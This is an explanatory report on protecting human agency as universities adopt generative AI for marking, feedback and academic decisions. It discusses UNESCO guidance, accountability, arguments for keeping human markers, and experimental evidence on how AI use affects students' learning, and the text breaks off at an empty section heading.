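# Protecting human agency when universities use generative AI in assessment, teaching and academic decisions

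## What is human agency in a university, and what does protecting it mean?

Human agency is the capacity of people to act intentionally, make informed choices and have real control over what happens. In higher education, the concern is whether students, teachers and researchers still make the decisions that matter when generative AI is used. Universities now use this software, which produces text, images or code on request, to mark essays, give feedback, tutor, screen applicants and flag misconduct. Students also use it to produce the work that universities judge. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, included protecting human agency in its 2023 recommendations on generative AI. The term has since spread through policy and research, though not always with the same meaning.

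In an invented but ordinary case, a second-year history student has an essay due on the causes of a famine. She asks a chatbot for possible arguments, picks one of the five it offers, has it draft two paragraphs, reworks them and writes the rest herself. Her department allows this if students declare it. Her lecturer has ninety essays to mark in two weeks. The university has bought a marking tool, which suggests a mark of 64 (an Upper Second on the usual UK scale) and produces half a page of comments. The lecturer skims the essay, changes a sentence in the comments and confirms the 64. A month later, an examination board approves the marks for the whole course.

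The student chose the argument and could have discarded the list, but she did not choose what was on it. If she knew too little about the famine to see what was missing, she had less choice than she thought. She is still responsible for the essay because she submitted it as hers. A committee that has never seen the essay decided to buy the marking tool. The lecturer could perhaps have declined to use it, but his timetable may already have assumed the hours it saves.

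It is hardest to say who decided the mark. The lecturer confirmed the software's 64 and could have entered a different mark. He decided it if he read the essay closely and came to agree with 64, but if he gave the essay two minutes with that number in front of him, he only signed off the software's mark. The board could also have changed it, but had only a spreadsheet to go on. When the student asks why she got 64 and not 70, somebody must give her reasons that relate to her essay. The lecturer is the obvious person to do so, but he may have no reasons of his own.

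### The software and the assessment

Earlier AI systems mainly classified information, recognised patterns or made predictions. *Friend or foe?* (2026), published by the European Union's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, defines generative AI as AI that produces new content in response to a user's instruction, called a prompt.

The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. Its developers first adjust it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then tune it further with examples and ratings of good answers. When the student types her request, the model computes which fragments are likely to come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A marking tool built on such a model produces the mark of 64 in the same way the chatbot produced the paragraphs, and a second run on the same essay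 may well return 62. A mark produced this way isn't necessarily wrong, and people have measured how closely such marks agree with human ones.

An AI agent (the term is unrelated to human agency) is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or the university's online learning platform, and set to run in a loop. The model receives a goal and generates a step, other software carries out the step, and the result goes back into the model until the task ends. When a chatbot writes a paragraph, the student still has to paste it somewhere before it has any effect. An agent with her password could open the assignment, write the essay and submit it, and an agent used by staff could mark all ninety essays and enter the results. People then lose the points at which they had to act, and could have stopped, unless someone builds those points back into the process.

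The purpose of the mark also matters. Summative assessment counts towards a result, while formative assessment is only meant to help the student improve. A poor comment from the marking tool does little harm on a practice draft, and the student can argue with it or ignore it. On the final essay, the same comment comes with a mark that goes on her record. Much coursework serves both purposes, so a rule that allows AI for feedback but forbids it for grading can be hard to apply.

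### Judgement, authority and accountability

*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) defines agency more fully, as a combination of intention, informed choice, meaningful control and influence over events. Agency therefore depends partly on the person, who has to know enough to choose, and partly on the situation, which has to allow her choice to make a difference. Discussions of AI in universities often fail to distinguish three things that this definition touches on.

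The ability to judge means having the knowledge, time and information to tell, for example, whether an essay deserves a 64. Authority is the power to make the decision, and final authority is the power to make it regardless of any earlier advice. Accountability is the duty to give reasons for a decision and to answer for it when it is wrong. The table shows what each means for the people in a university and for the university itself.

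| | Ability to judge | Authority to decide | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Can tell whether a generated paragraph is accurate and makes the point she intends | Chooses the argument and, within the rules, the help she uses | Answers for the submitted work and for an honest account of the help |
| Teacher | Knows the subject and the standard well enough to mark without a suggestion | Sets the task; changes or rejects a suggested mark | Explains the mark to the student and to colleagues |
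| Researcher | Can check a generated analysis or reference against the data or the source | Chooses the question, the method and the claims | Answers for what appears in print and corrects it |
| Institution | Employs people who can test a system before and after buying it | Buys, limits and switches off systems | Answers to students and regulators, and provides a route of appeal |

Judgement, authority and accountability were often separate in universities long before AI. A doctoral student who helps with marking may judge essays better than anyone on the examination board but have no authority over the result. AI makes this separation easier. A lecturer marking ninety essays with AI can stop using his own judgement while keeping his full authority and accountability, and nothing in the record will show it. A rule that "a human makes the final decision" does not change this. A training course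 may improve students' judgement but give them no say over the tools the university buys.

Some scholars doubt that agency belongs to individuals. Poudyal (2026), in *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency*, treats it as "co-agency", which arises between students, teachers and AI systems. On this view it makes little sense to ask how much of the famine essay was really the student's. Poudyal asks instead for openness about who assigned which tasks to the software, and insists that people always remain accountable for claims to knowledge. The paper is conceptual, with no data and no formal criteria for selecting the literature it draws on, so it offers a way of describing the case more than evidence about it. Its position does expose a difficulty, because if judgement is shared but accountability is not, the lecturer answers for more than he controls. Either he must get more control, through more time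 or the right to refuse the tool, or those who chose the tool must take on part of the accountability.

### UNESCO's seven measures

The best-known statement of what protection requires is section 4.2 of the *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, which Fengchun Miao and Wayne Holmes wrote for UNESCO in 2023. The UN's Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed (2026), called the *Guidance* the first global guidance on the subject in *Education a ‘Global Good’, Deputy Secretary-General Says on International Day*. When it was published, fewer than 10% of schools and universities had formal guidance on AI, according to a UNESCO figure in the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI has disrupted education* (2023). The Forum's article also lists "Protect human agency" second among eight measures for institutions, and section 4.2 breaks that measure down into seven.

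Four of the seven protect learning:

- Protect learners' own motivation to learn, and people's autonomy over how they research, teach and study.
- Keep generative AI out of uses that would deprive students of the chance to develop through observation, experiment, discussion and independent reasoning.
- Make sure that students have enough contact with other people and with work that people made, and prevent dependence on the tools.
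- Use the tools to ease the pressure of homework and examinations, and avoid adding to it.

To give people a say in how AI is used, institutions should tell learners what data AI systems collect about them, how the systems use it and what effect that may have. They should also consult researchers, teachers and learners before deciding whether and how to deploy a tool across the institution, and encourage them to question its methods, accuracy and built-in values.

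The remaining measure concerns high-stakes decisions, in which institutions should not cede human accountability to generative AI.

These measures have no legal force, and they can conflict. A tool that reduces the pressure of writing an essay may also remove the independent reasoning. The measure on high-stakes decisions protects accountability, which doesn't guarantee that anyone exercised judgement. A university could claim to meet it in the famine case because a named lecturer signed the mark and would have to answer an appeal, even if he hadn't judged the work himself. UNESCO's measures on thinking and dependence are mostly about learners, although a marker can rely on a tool as heavily as a student can.

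### What UNESCO has added since 2023

In 2024 UNESCO published two competency frameworks setting out what teachers and students should know and be able to do with AI. Miao and Mutlu Cukurova wrote the teacher framework, which has 15 competencies in five areas, and they warn that AI can reduce teaching to automated tasks in ways that devalue teachers, according to NDTV's *United Nations Body Shares Framework To Make Teachers AI-Ready*. The student framework has 12 competencies in four areas.

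Both list human agency and human accountability as separate competencies, at successive levels. Fengchun Miao's conference slides, *Human-centred AI competency development*, describe what teachers learn at each level. At the basic level, they learn that over-reliance on AI undermines thinking skills and agency. At the next, they learn that accountability is a legal obligation, and what can go wrong in assessment when nobody is accountable. Miao also says that teachers should not have to answer for conditions beyond their duties, a limit that is relevant to the lecturer's position.

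UNESCO wrote these frameworks with schools in mind. Miao has proposed versions for higher education, with a new area on AI for research, after 1,178 university teachers from 68 countries evaluated the competencies. Human accountability scored 94.2% and human agency 92%, compared with 88.5% for AI-assisted teaching. Miao's slides do not include the question teachers were asked, and almost everything on the list scored above 80%, so the figures show general approval but little about priorities.

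In 2025, UNESCO made preserving human agency in a world of automation the theme of the International Day of Education. Its concept note, *Artificial Intelligence and education* (2025), covers software already used in university admission, instruction and certification. UNESCO wants education to help people decide which tasks to hand to AI and which to keep "firmly in human hands", and it describes the question of who answers for the actions of machines as urgent and still open. It also calls for research on deferring machine choices to human judgement where there is ambiguity. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing the ambiguity. If a marking tool wrongly gives an essay 64 and explains the mark confidently, the lecturer has no sign that the essay needs a second reading.

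The most recent addition is a political declaration with eight priorities, which education ministers and delegates from 23 countries adopted at UNESCO's Digital Learning Week in September 2026. 穆灿灿 (2026) reported it for a Chinese education newspaper in *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》*. The signatories want AI systems in education to be open to audit, and they treat teacher training as a precondition for using them. They also commit to building the capacity to evaluate and monitor these systems and, where necessary, to stop using them. Most of this concerns the institution's row in the table, which earlier guidance gave less attention.

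However, controlling what institutions buy addresses only part of the problem. Shafika Isaacs, who heads UNESCO's work on technology and AI in education, pointed out in Arab News' *UNESCO calls for safeguards as AI use spreads in classrooms* that students and teachers now use AI privately without first asking whether there is a policy. In UNESCO's 2026 survey of its university chairs, a worldwide network of academics, 93% believed that students use generative AI for their assignments, two thirds wanted clear rules and fewer than 1% wanted a ban, according to Gabon Media Time's *Unesco : les capacités cognitives des étudiants utilisateurs d’IA en déclin*. The survey records academics' impressions and does not measure what students do.

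### Four sources of agency

UNESCO's texts list what institutions should do, while Viberg and her co-authors try to explain where agency comes from when people work with AI, and so what there is to protect. Their report came out of a workshop at Marbach Castle in Germany in June 2025, where researchers from several disciplines discussed scenarios involving three AI systems. It records the researchers' reasoning but does not test it. The report is also not wholly independent of UNESCO, because Cukurova helped write both it and the teacher framework.

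Oversight is the source that policy documents mention most. It means arrangements in which a person can understand, question, change or stop what an AI system produces. Viberg and colleagues adopt four conditions for it from earlier work on meaningful human control. One is that people's responsibilities should match their actual capacity for control.

Developers and teachers achieve complementarity by design, dividing the work so that software supports human judgement rather than replacing it. The software can do lower-level tasks and leave complex decisions to the teacher, or it can generate several options so that the teacher has to think about which one suits the class. In the famine case, the marking tool might check the references and leave the mark blank. The participants disagreed about whether every gain in efficiency must reduce reflection. Part of their worry came from "System 0",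 an idea from cognitive science that treats AI as an extra layer of thinking outside the person, whose results people may accept without much scrutiny.

Students and teachers need competencies in using AI because nobody can make AI systems transparent to every user. They have to learn when to trust, challenge or override an output, preferably by practising where little is at stake. They also have to want to use these skills. The report cites research by Demszky and colleagues on teachers' professional learning with AI, in which more choice was most helpful to teachers who were already motivated to improve.

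The last source is relations. Agency, on this account, depends on colleagues, institutional routines and the available tools as well as on the individual. Suppose software drafts the feedback on all ninety essays. The lecturer could spend the hours he saves talking with students about their feedback, or his department could use them to assign him another course. The same software would add much to anyone's agency only in the first case.

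The participants concluded that oversight is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human agency. It is easy to see why it is not sufficient. The lecturer had every formal power of oversight but lacked the time to use it, and the workshop participants heard that pressure to cut costs pushes institutions towards full automation. Oversight can even reduce agency if it brings rigid procedures or heavy monitoring of staff and students. The claim that oversight is necessary seems to conflict with another passage of the report, which accepts that automating some tasks without any human oversight could increase agency by freeing people for better work. The two claims are consistent only if oversight is necessary for the system as a whole and for the most important decisions, but not for some of the others. A university then has to specify which decisions need oversight, and the report leaves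 open where the boundary lies between tasks for AI and tasks for human judgement.

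## Why should people keep decisions that software could make?

Viberg and colleagues left open which tasks software should do and which people should do, and a university deciding this needs a reason for each decision it keeps for people. The usual reason is that AI makes mistakes, which is a good reason while it is true but weakens as the software improves. One way to find reasons that would last is to imagine a perfect marker, a system that always gives the mark a panel of careful, rested experts would agree on. Only some of the arguments for human decisions would still hold if such a system existed.

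The arguments also support different amounts of human involvement. With a human final say, a person keeps final authority over the decision. With human participation, which is less than that, people read the work or hear the student, but software may produce the result. With only a right of appeal, software decides and a person reviews the case if the student asks.

### The case for software

In *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, Prince Sarpong (2026) considers an examiner marking 100 postgraduate finance scripts. The examiner must trace each early slip through the calculations that follow it, but working memory can hold only a few new items at a time. By the 40th script, Sarpong argues, the examiner has moved from analysis to mental shortcuts, so the feedback is certain to be worse than on the fifth. He would have AI check the calculations and compare each script with the marking criteria,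 while the academic edits the comments, spot-checks the difficult parts and makes the final judgement. He concedes that this may save little time, but expects it to improve quality and consistency.

Some decline over a long stack of scripts is plausible, though Sarpong offers no data for the 40th script and general facts about memory cannot show that every examiner declines. In *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?*, Schwartz (2025) describes a middle-school English teacher who, about halfway through a stack of essays, becomes more lenient or skips comments she would have written 17 papers earlier. A professor writing for the Hannah Arendt Center (2013) admits that the order of the essays matters and describes struggling to stay awake for some of them. Rest would not solve every problem with human marking. *They want You to Read Their Work* (2025) cites research showing that judgements often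 vary between teachers and that a student's ethnic or economic background can influence them.

Sarpong's solution is less convincing than his account of the problem. If tired examiners fall back on shortcuts, the easiest one is to accept a finished set of comments and the mark that comes with it, and editing 100 of those is tiring too. Smaller stacks, breaks and a shuffled order would also reduce the unfairness.

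Consistency is an advantage of some software. A program that compares quiz answers with a key gives the same score every time. A generative model may give the same work different marks, although a department could reduce the variation by running it several times and averaging the results. Consistent marks can also be wrong. *Human or AI?* (2025), which compared AI with teaching assistants in marking design coursework, found that the AI tended to give too much credit on one part of the task.

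The time that automation saves may matter more. A columnist in the Malay Mail argues that AI can find missing citations and spelling mistakes in a 100-page dissertation, leaving the examiner free for deeper criticism. Schulz (2014), in *Machine Grading and Moral Learning*, reports a similar promise from the makers of earlier essay-marking software, who wanted to make graded essays possible in online courses with huge enrolments. The teacher in Schwartz's article used to set fewer essays because she knew how many hours they would take to mark. Refusing automation can therefore leave students with less practice. Automation could increase agency, provided that students and teachers get the time it saves.

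Another objection is that banning a useful tool for students' own good is paternalistic, because students are adults and may normally decide what help to use. This is persuasive for optional reading or private revision, but less so for work that counts towards a degree, because employers and future patients rely on the degree as evidence of what the student can do.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tested four possible grounds for a legal right to have a person decide: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He found that none justifies such a right in general. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sums up his alternative as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Insisting that people decide can make decisions worse. In 2018,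 under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, dropped a machine-learning tool that was good at locating defective water pipes, and the people who took over from it found far fewer.

Huq was writing about American public bodies that grant benefits or use coercion, and he made two exceptions. He would not let machines make decisions that involve moral judgement, or decisions where there is nothing suitable to measure and predict. Many university decisions may fall under one of these exceptions.

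### Accountability

The argument from accountability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a decision matters to a student, someone must be able to give reasons for it and take the blame if it is wrong.
2. People can fairly take the blame only for what they knew about and could control.
3. Nobody fully knows or controls how a system that learns from data reaches a particular result.
4. A university should therefore leave decisions that matter to people.

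The second and third premises come from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Normally the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, not as rules that people can inspect, and some systems keep changing while in use. He imagines an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost to her company. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator did nothing wrong. Matthias called cases like this, where nobody has enough control over the machine to deserve the blame, the responsibility gap.

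A marking tool fits this description only in part. The university can insist on a fixed version and test it on old essays to learn how often the tool is wrong and by how much. Matthias would reply that a statistic can't rule out an error in an individual case, and he is right that an error rate doesn't explain why one student got 64. But he also assumed that society could not do without learning machines. Universities marked essays for a long time without them, so those who introduce a tool can fairly take the blame for that choice, although the student still lacks the reasons for the mark.

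It is hard to keep a person responsible for software's results just by having him check each one. Matthias wrote in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. If every such machine could have an expert beside it, he argued, nobody would need the machine. Universities have experts, but those experts are short of time. A lecturer who checks every mark properly saves little time, as Sarpong admits. If he doesn't check properly, he lacks the control that would make it fair to blame him.

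If software marked perfectly, there would be no errors for anyone to answer for. Students would still be owed reasons for their marks, which the software might supply if its reasons were true and people could verify them. Students would also still need a right of appeal, because without challenges nobody would discover that the software had started making errors. For today's software, the argument supports giving a person the final say wherever the result matters, and that person has to know the student's work well enough to explain the mark.

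Appeals have their own difficulties. In the exam study *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the instructor reviewed every AI grade before it counted, and any student could request a regrade. However, students couldn't tell whether the AI or the instructor had graded their work, and people are less likely to challenge a machine they do not know about. Fear of a lower mark may also deter them. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a university class drawing up a "Student Bill of AI Rights". The instructions included the example of a right to appeal any AI grade to a human without penalty. An AI system wrote those instructions, so the exercise is weak evidence of what students would have asked for unprompted, but the condition about penalties is sensible. A harder problem is that adding human review even to a simple algorithm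 tends to produce more mistakes, according to an article in the online magazine Psyche.

### Development

People learn to judge work by judging it. Students need this ability after they leave, and staff need it to teach and set standards. If software does all the judging, both groups lose the practice, so people should keep doing some of it themselves. A schoolteacher with 20 years' experience writes in Edutopia that assessing students' work has been her richest source of professional development, and that the "skill atrophy" people fear in students applies to teachers too. This is one person's account, but researchers have studied the effect on students more closely.

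The premises are plausible, but they only support giving people practice, which does not require giving them the final say. A new lecturer could mark twenty old essays, compare her marks with a perfect marker's, and perhaps learn faster than she would alone. The premises also do not require anyone to mark every essay, since the ninetieth probably teaches a marker less than the tenth.

The argument helps to separate the tasks people should keep from those software can do. In *What We Give Up When We Let AI Decide*, Watkins contrasts automating the logistics of marking, such as scanning and sorting handwritten answers, with automating the judgement. Sorting scans teaches a lecturer very little, so on this argument a university loses little by automating it.

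Students would need their own judgement even if a perfect marker existed, because they will have to judge work that no university marks. The case for staff keeping theirs is weaker, but someone has to decide what the standard should be when a subject changes, and a department whose members had stopped judging work would find that difficult. This supports regular human participation.

### Relationship

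Universities offer students, among other things, the attention of people who know the subject and take their work seriously. Software can produce comments on an essay but cannot take an interest in the student who wrote it. If only software marks the essay, the student loses that attention even when the mark is correct, so a person should read it.

Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* argues that software removes a source of motivation. Students work partly because a teacher expects something of them and will be proud or disappointed, and a feedback service can be neither. Watkins, in *The Dangers of using AI to Grade*, adds that responding to written work carries the assumption that somebody will read it. Staff and students in the University of Cambridge's focus groups spoke of a "social contract" on this point. But expectations alone are a weak reason to keep human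 markers, because they can change. Ian Bauckham, England's chief regulator of school examinations, says that students' legitimate expectations "currently" include marking by trained examiners, which leaves room for change. A university could tell students in advance that software will mark their work and so break no promise, but they would still lose a human reader.

How much students lose when software takes over marking depends on the relationship they had with their teacher. A lecturer who spends two minutes on each of ninety essays has little relationship with the students who wrote them. Personal attention can also be unfair. The professor at the Hannah Arendt Center often tries again to understand a difficult sentence if it comes from a student he has come to trust, which disadvantages an equally able student he doesn't know. Many universities hide names from markers to prevent this,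 deliberately giving up some of the relationship.

This argument would hold even if software marked with perfect accuracy. It supports human participation, above all in supervision, conversation and comments on drafts, where knowing the student helps and does less harm to fairness. It doesn't require the person who reads the essay to set the mark.

### Diversity

In many subjects good work takes several forms, and examiners value them differently. If most universities rely on the same few models, the preferences built into those models will apply almost everywhere. Students whose work does not fit those preferences will lose marks repeatedly, and others will learn to write for the model. On this argument, universities should keep a variety of judges.

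*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls the shared use of systems or their components "algorithmic monoculture". It defines the risk as "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get the same result from every organisation. The best evidence comes from recruitment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by algorithms from one vendor. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. For students, a similar risk could arise across courses, because one marking tool could misjudge the same student in each.

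When different people mark a student's courses, their random errors, such as those caused by tiredness, partly cancel out in her average, but a single model's consistent bias does not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose nine markers each mark one of her nine courses, and their errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 6 marks. The error in her average then has a standard deviation of 6/√9, or 2 marks. If one model instead marks all nine courses and consistently gives her way of arguing 4 marks too few, her average is 4 marks too low, and further courses marked the same way will not correct it.

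Sharing a model does not always have this effect. In a poster on their 2022 work, Bommasani and colleagues report that shared training data made outcomes more alike. Their results were "more complicated" for foundation models, which are large general models that developers build other products on. But the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) warns of "homogenised" grading that underestimates brilliance. Students' use of AI may also make their work more alike before anyone marks it. Poudyal cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI made individual pieces of work more creative but more similar to one another.

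If a question has one right answer, a perfect marker would find it and a variety of judges would add nothing. The test of a perfect marker is hard to apply when careful experts disagree for good reasons, because there is no single mark for the machine to match. A university could also get variety by using several different models, and lecturers trained in the same department can share the same tastes. The argument for variety therefore supports involving several independent judges, and people are at present the most obvious way to get them.

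### Purpose

The last argument is about what education is for. Gert Biesta's *Risking Ourselves in Education* (2020) distinguishes three domains of purpose. Qualification gives students knowledge and skills. Socialization introduces them to cultures, traditions and practices. Subjectification concerns their freedom to exist as subjects of their own lives, not as objects of what other people want from them.

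Biesta explains subjectification with a story from a residential school that Homer Lane ran in Dorset from 1913 to 1918, mainly for young people with criminal convictions. An unhappy boy named Jason said he would like to smash the school's teacups. Lane handed him a poker, and Jason smashed some. Lane then gave his own watch to Jason and dared him to smash that too. Jason hesitated and put it down, and the next morning he asked for work to pay for the cups. Lane left the decision to Jason without telling him what kind of person to become, and Biesta stresses that Jason was free to break the watch.

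In Biesta's view, education should help students become subjects of their own lives, which can happen only when something is up to them and they have time to meet resistance and work through it. Biesta does not discuss AI, but software that picks the topic, plans the argument and removes each difficulty in advance takes away those opportunities. The decisions that shape a student's work should therefore stay with the student.

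One could reply that a student who lets a chatbot write her essay has also made a free choice. Biesta does not count every choice as freedom, because he thinks a person's desires must pass a "reality check" against the world and other people. But he offers no test for which uses of a tool would fail that check, and a general ban would again let someone else decide for the student. The paternalism objection is therefore strongest here, because Biesta himself insists that students must be able to refuse what their teachers intend. Thompson (2024), in *Rethinking Subjectification*, also sees a tension between Biesta's account of education's purpose and the function education has historically served.

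This argument would hold even if software marked perfectly, because it is about students' choices and not the accuracy of marks. It therefore has little bearing on who should mark. Biesta does not think students should be tested on subjectification, so marks belong mainly to qualification. The argument supports letting students choose the question, defend their answer and refuse help. It applies most clearly to the arrangement *Bullshit Universities* warns of, in which AI tutors and grades students who use AI to complete the work and never meet a human teacher.

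### A quiz, a dissertation and an expulsion

The arguments are stronger for some tasks than for others. For each task, the table gives the least human involvement that the arguments together support, both with today's software and with a system that never makes a mistake.

| Task | Today's software | A perfect system |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | Right of appeal | Right of appeal |
| Dissertation mark | Final say for examiners who have read the work | Human participation, with a right of appeal |
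| Expulsion | Final say for a panel that has heard the student | Final say for a panel that has heard the student |

In a multiple-choice quiz, the lecturer exercises judgement when she writes the questions and the answer key, and the software only compares students' answers with the key. Queen Mary University of London recommends conventional automated marking for such tasks because it is predictable and open to audit, while AI should "draft, not decide" where a task needs human judgement. With no prose to read, marking by hand would waste time and introduce errors. A student may still find that two answers are defensible, and needs someone with the power to correct the key for the whole class. If AI had written the questions, a person would have to check them before the quiz.

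Examiners should have the final say on a dissertation's mark and be able to defend it with their own reasons, though they can still use software to check references and calculations. One examiner may find an unusual method original where another finds it confused, which brings the mark close to Huq's exception for things that nobody can suitably measure. Sarpong describes a finance professor who examines a thesis built on a specialised statistical technique, has no time to learn it and skims the method. AI might help such an examiner, but he cannot assess its account of the technique if he cannot assess the technique itself. A second examiner who knows the technique would be a better remedy.

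If software could mark dissertations perfectly, there would be no case for giving an examiner the final say, because any change to the mark would make it less accurate. The arguments from development, relationship and purpose would still give people reasons to read the dissertation and discuss it with its author.

Before expelling a student for cheating, a university must decide whether she cheated and what she deserves. A perfect system could answer the first question, but the second depends on her intentions, her circumstances and how much mercy a first offence should receive. Weighing these is a moral judgement, which Huq himself would keep from machines. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. The student also has a claim to answer the charge in front of people who can change their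 minds.

A right of appeal is not enough, because it leaves a student who may already have lost her place to find the error and prove it. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one conscientious official checked. A panel may not take the same care. Danielle Citron, a legal scholar, warned in 2008 that hearings lose their value when the officers in charge presume that the computer is right, and Solove and Matsumi add that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. A panel with authority over a student has little basis for judging her if it sees only a software score. It needs evidence that does not come from the software and enough time to hear from her.

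## What happens to students' own thinking when AI does part of the work?

The argument from development depends on the assumption that people lose something when software does their judging for them, which researchers can test in students. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when a person hands part of a mental task to a tool, such as a shopping list or calculator. Offloading frees attention for the rest of the task. Its drawback, as Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) describe it in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, is that people are less involved in the processes through which they learn.

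How much this matters depends on which step the AI does. If the history student asks a chatbot to format her references, she misses very little of what her course is meant to teach. If she asks it for the causes of the famine, she skips recalling what she has read, comparing explanations and noticing what she cannot explain. Her essay may still be better than one she would have written alone, but its quality shows how well she works with a chatbot rather than what she could do without one in a seminar or an examination.

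A student using AI may also feel in control the whole time and be wrong. Researchers therefore need to measure what students learn, using a test taken without the tool; how much control they feel, using a questionnaire; and how much control they exercise, by looking at what they asked the AI for, what they accepted and what they changed.

### Tests with and without the tool

The best-known experiment, described in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), took place in Turkish high schools, not universities. Pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4, some through a standard chat interface and others through a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. The standard interface improved pupils' practice work but lowered their results in a later exam without AI. The hints reduced this harm but, according to *Impacts of generative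 AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), gave pupils no significant advantage in unaided work. Darvishi and colleagues (2024) studied AI assistance and agency among students who gave feedback on each other's work.

Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a randomised study of 117 university students. Those who used ChatGPT improved their essays more than the other groups, but they did not gain significantly more knowledge or become significantly better at applying it elsewhere. The study's title warns of "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students stop planning, checking and evaluating their own work because the tool lets them finish without doing so.

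A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can hide the gap between how students perform with AI and without it if it mixes the two kinds of test. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved academic performance on average, but "performance" could refer to results on either kind of test.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants, and separated exam results with AI from those without it. When students could use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than those who had not. That would move an average student ahead of roughly another quarter of the class. When nobody could use AI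 in the exam, the difference was practically zero (−0.06 SD).

The second figure's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.36 to 0.24, so the true effect of learning with AI could be a moderate loss or a modest gain. Only four of the ten studies were experiments, and only six involved university students. The evidence is strong enough to show that scores on AI-assisted exams don't prove learning, but too weak to show that AI makes no difference to what students learn.

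### A trial in which AI access helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran a randomised trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. In half the computer rooms, students could use any AI tool and were given a ChatGPT account. In the others, they could use only ordinary resources such as web search and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a short test without help. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, both without AI.

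Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were 3.9 points ahead. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 7% of the time. Their second essays were also slightly better, but that result was similarly uncertain.

Cheating may explain part of the first result. Students with AI access broke the test rules more often, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. The fixed time limit is a bigger reason for caution, because students in the trial used the time they saved on writing mostly to read and search, but at home they might have spent it on something else. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

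Other trials report gains. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 of them, from schools and universities, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. In one of these trials, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained 187 dental students with instructional videos, and the students who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 SD higher on an unaided skills test than those who didn't. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found substantial gains from an AI tutor built for undergraduate physics. Lehmann and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with German university students learning to program, and their estimates were positive but not statistically significant.

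The Middlebury trial also suggests why results vary so much. A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and grouped the students by whether ChatGPT had worked with them, done the work for them, or both. The table shows each group's lead over the students without AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of ChatGPT | First test | First essay, with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later, without AI |
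|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the student (61% of users) | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Both (27%) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Did the work for the student (9%) | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted by far the best first essays, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. However, these students made up 9% of users, which is probably fewer than ten people. Students also chose how to use the tool, so those who delegated may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

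### Why the same chatbot can help or harm

Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a small economic model. A student divides her effort between research, *r*, and writing, *w*. Both add to her knowledge, *K*, while the quality of her essay, *Q*, depends on her writing and on what she knows:

*K* = *ar* + *bw*

*Q* = *w* + *cK*

Here *a* and *b* are what she learns from each unit of effort, and *c* is how much of her knowledge shows in the essay. She values both knowledge and a good essay, and each further unit of effort is harder for her than the last. AI can tutor her, which raises *a*. It can also write the essay, and then the essay's quality no longer depends on her work.

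In an invented example, *a* and *b* are 1, *c* is 0.5, she values a unit of knowledge and a unit of quality equally, and an effort of *x* in either activity subtracts *x*²/2 from her net benefit. Without AI, she does best with 1.5 units of research and 2.5 of writing, which give her 4 units of knowledge. With a tutor that raises *a* to 1.5, she ends up with about 5.9.

If AI only writes the essay, the student puts 1 unit of effort into each activity, because her interest in the subject is the only remaining reward for effort, and her knowledge falls to 2. If AI both tutors her and writes the essay, her knowledge reaches 3.25, which is still less than it would be without AI.

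In this model, a student does less of her own thinking because of her incentives, not because AI makes mistakes. If a chatbot wrote perfect essays, she would be more tempted to delegate the work. A student who cares more about the subject will keep doing her own work for longer, but a course that rewards only the submitted essay does little to help her.

### How much control students feel

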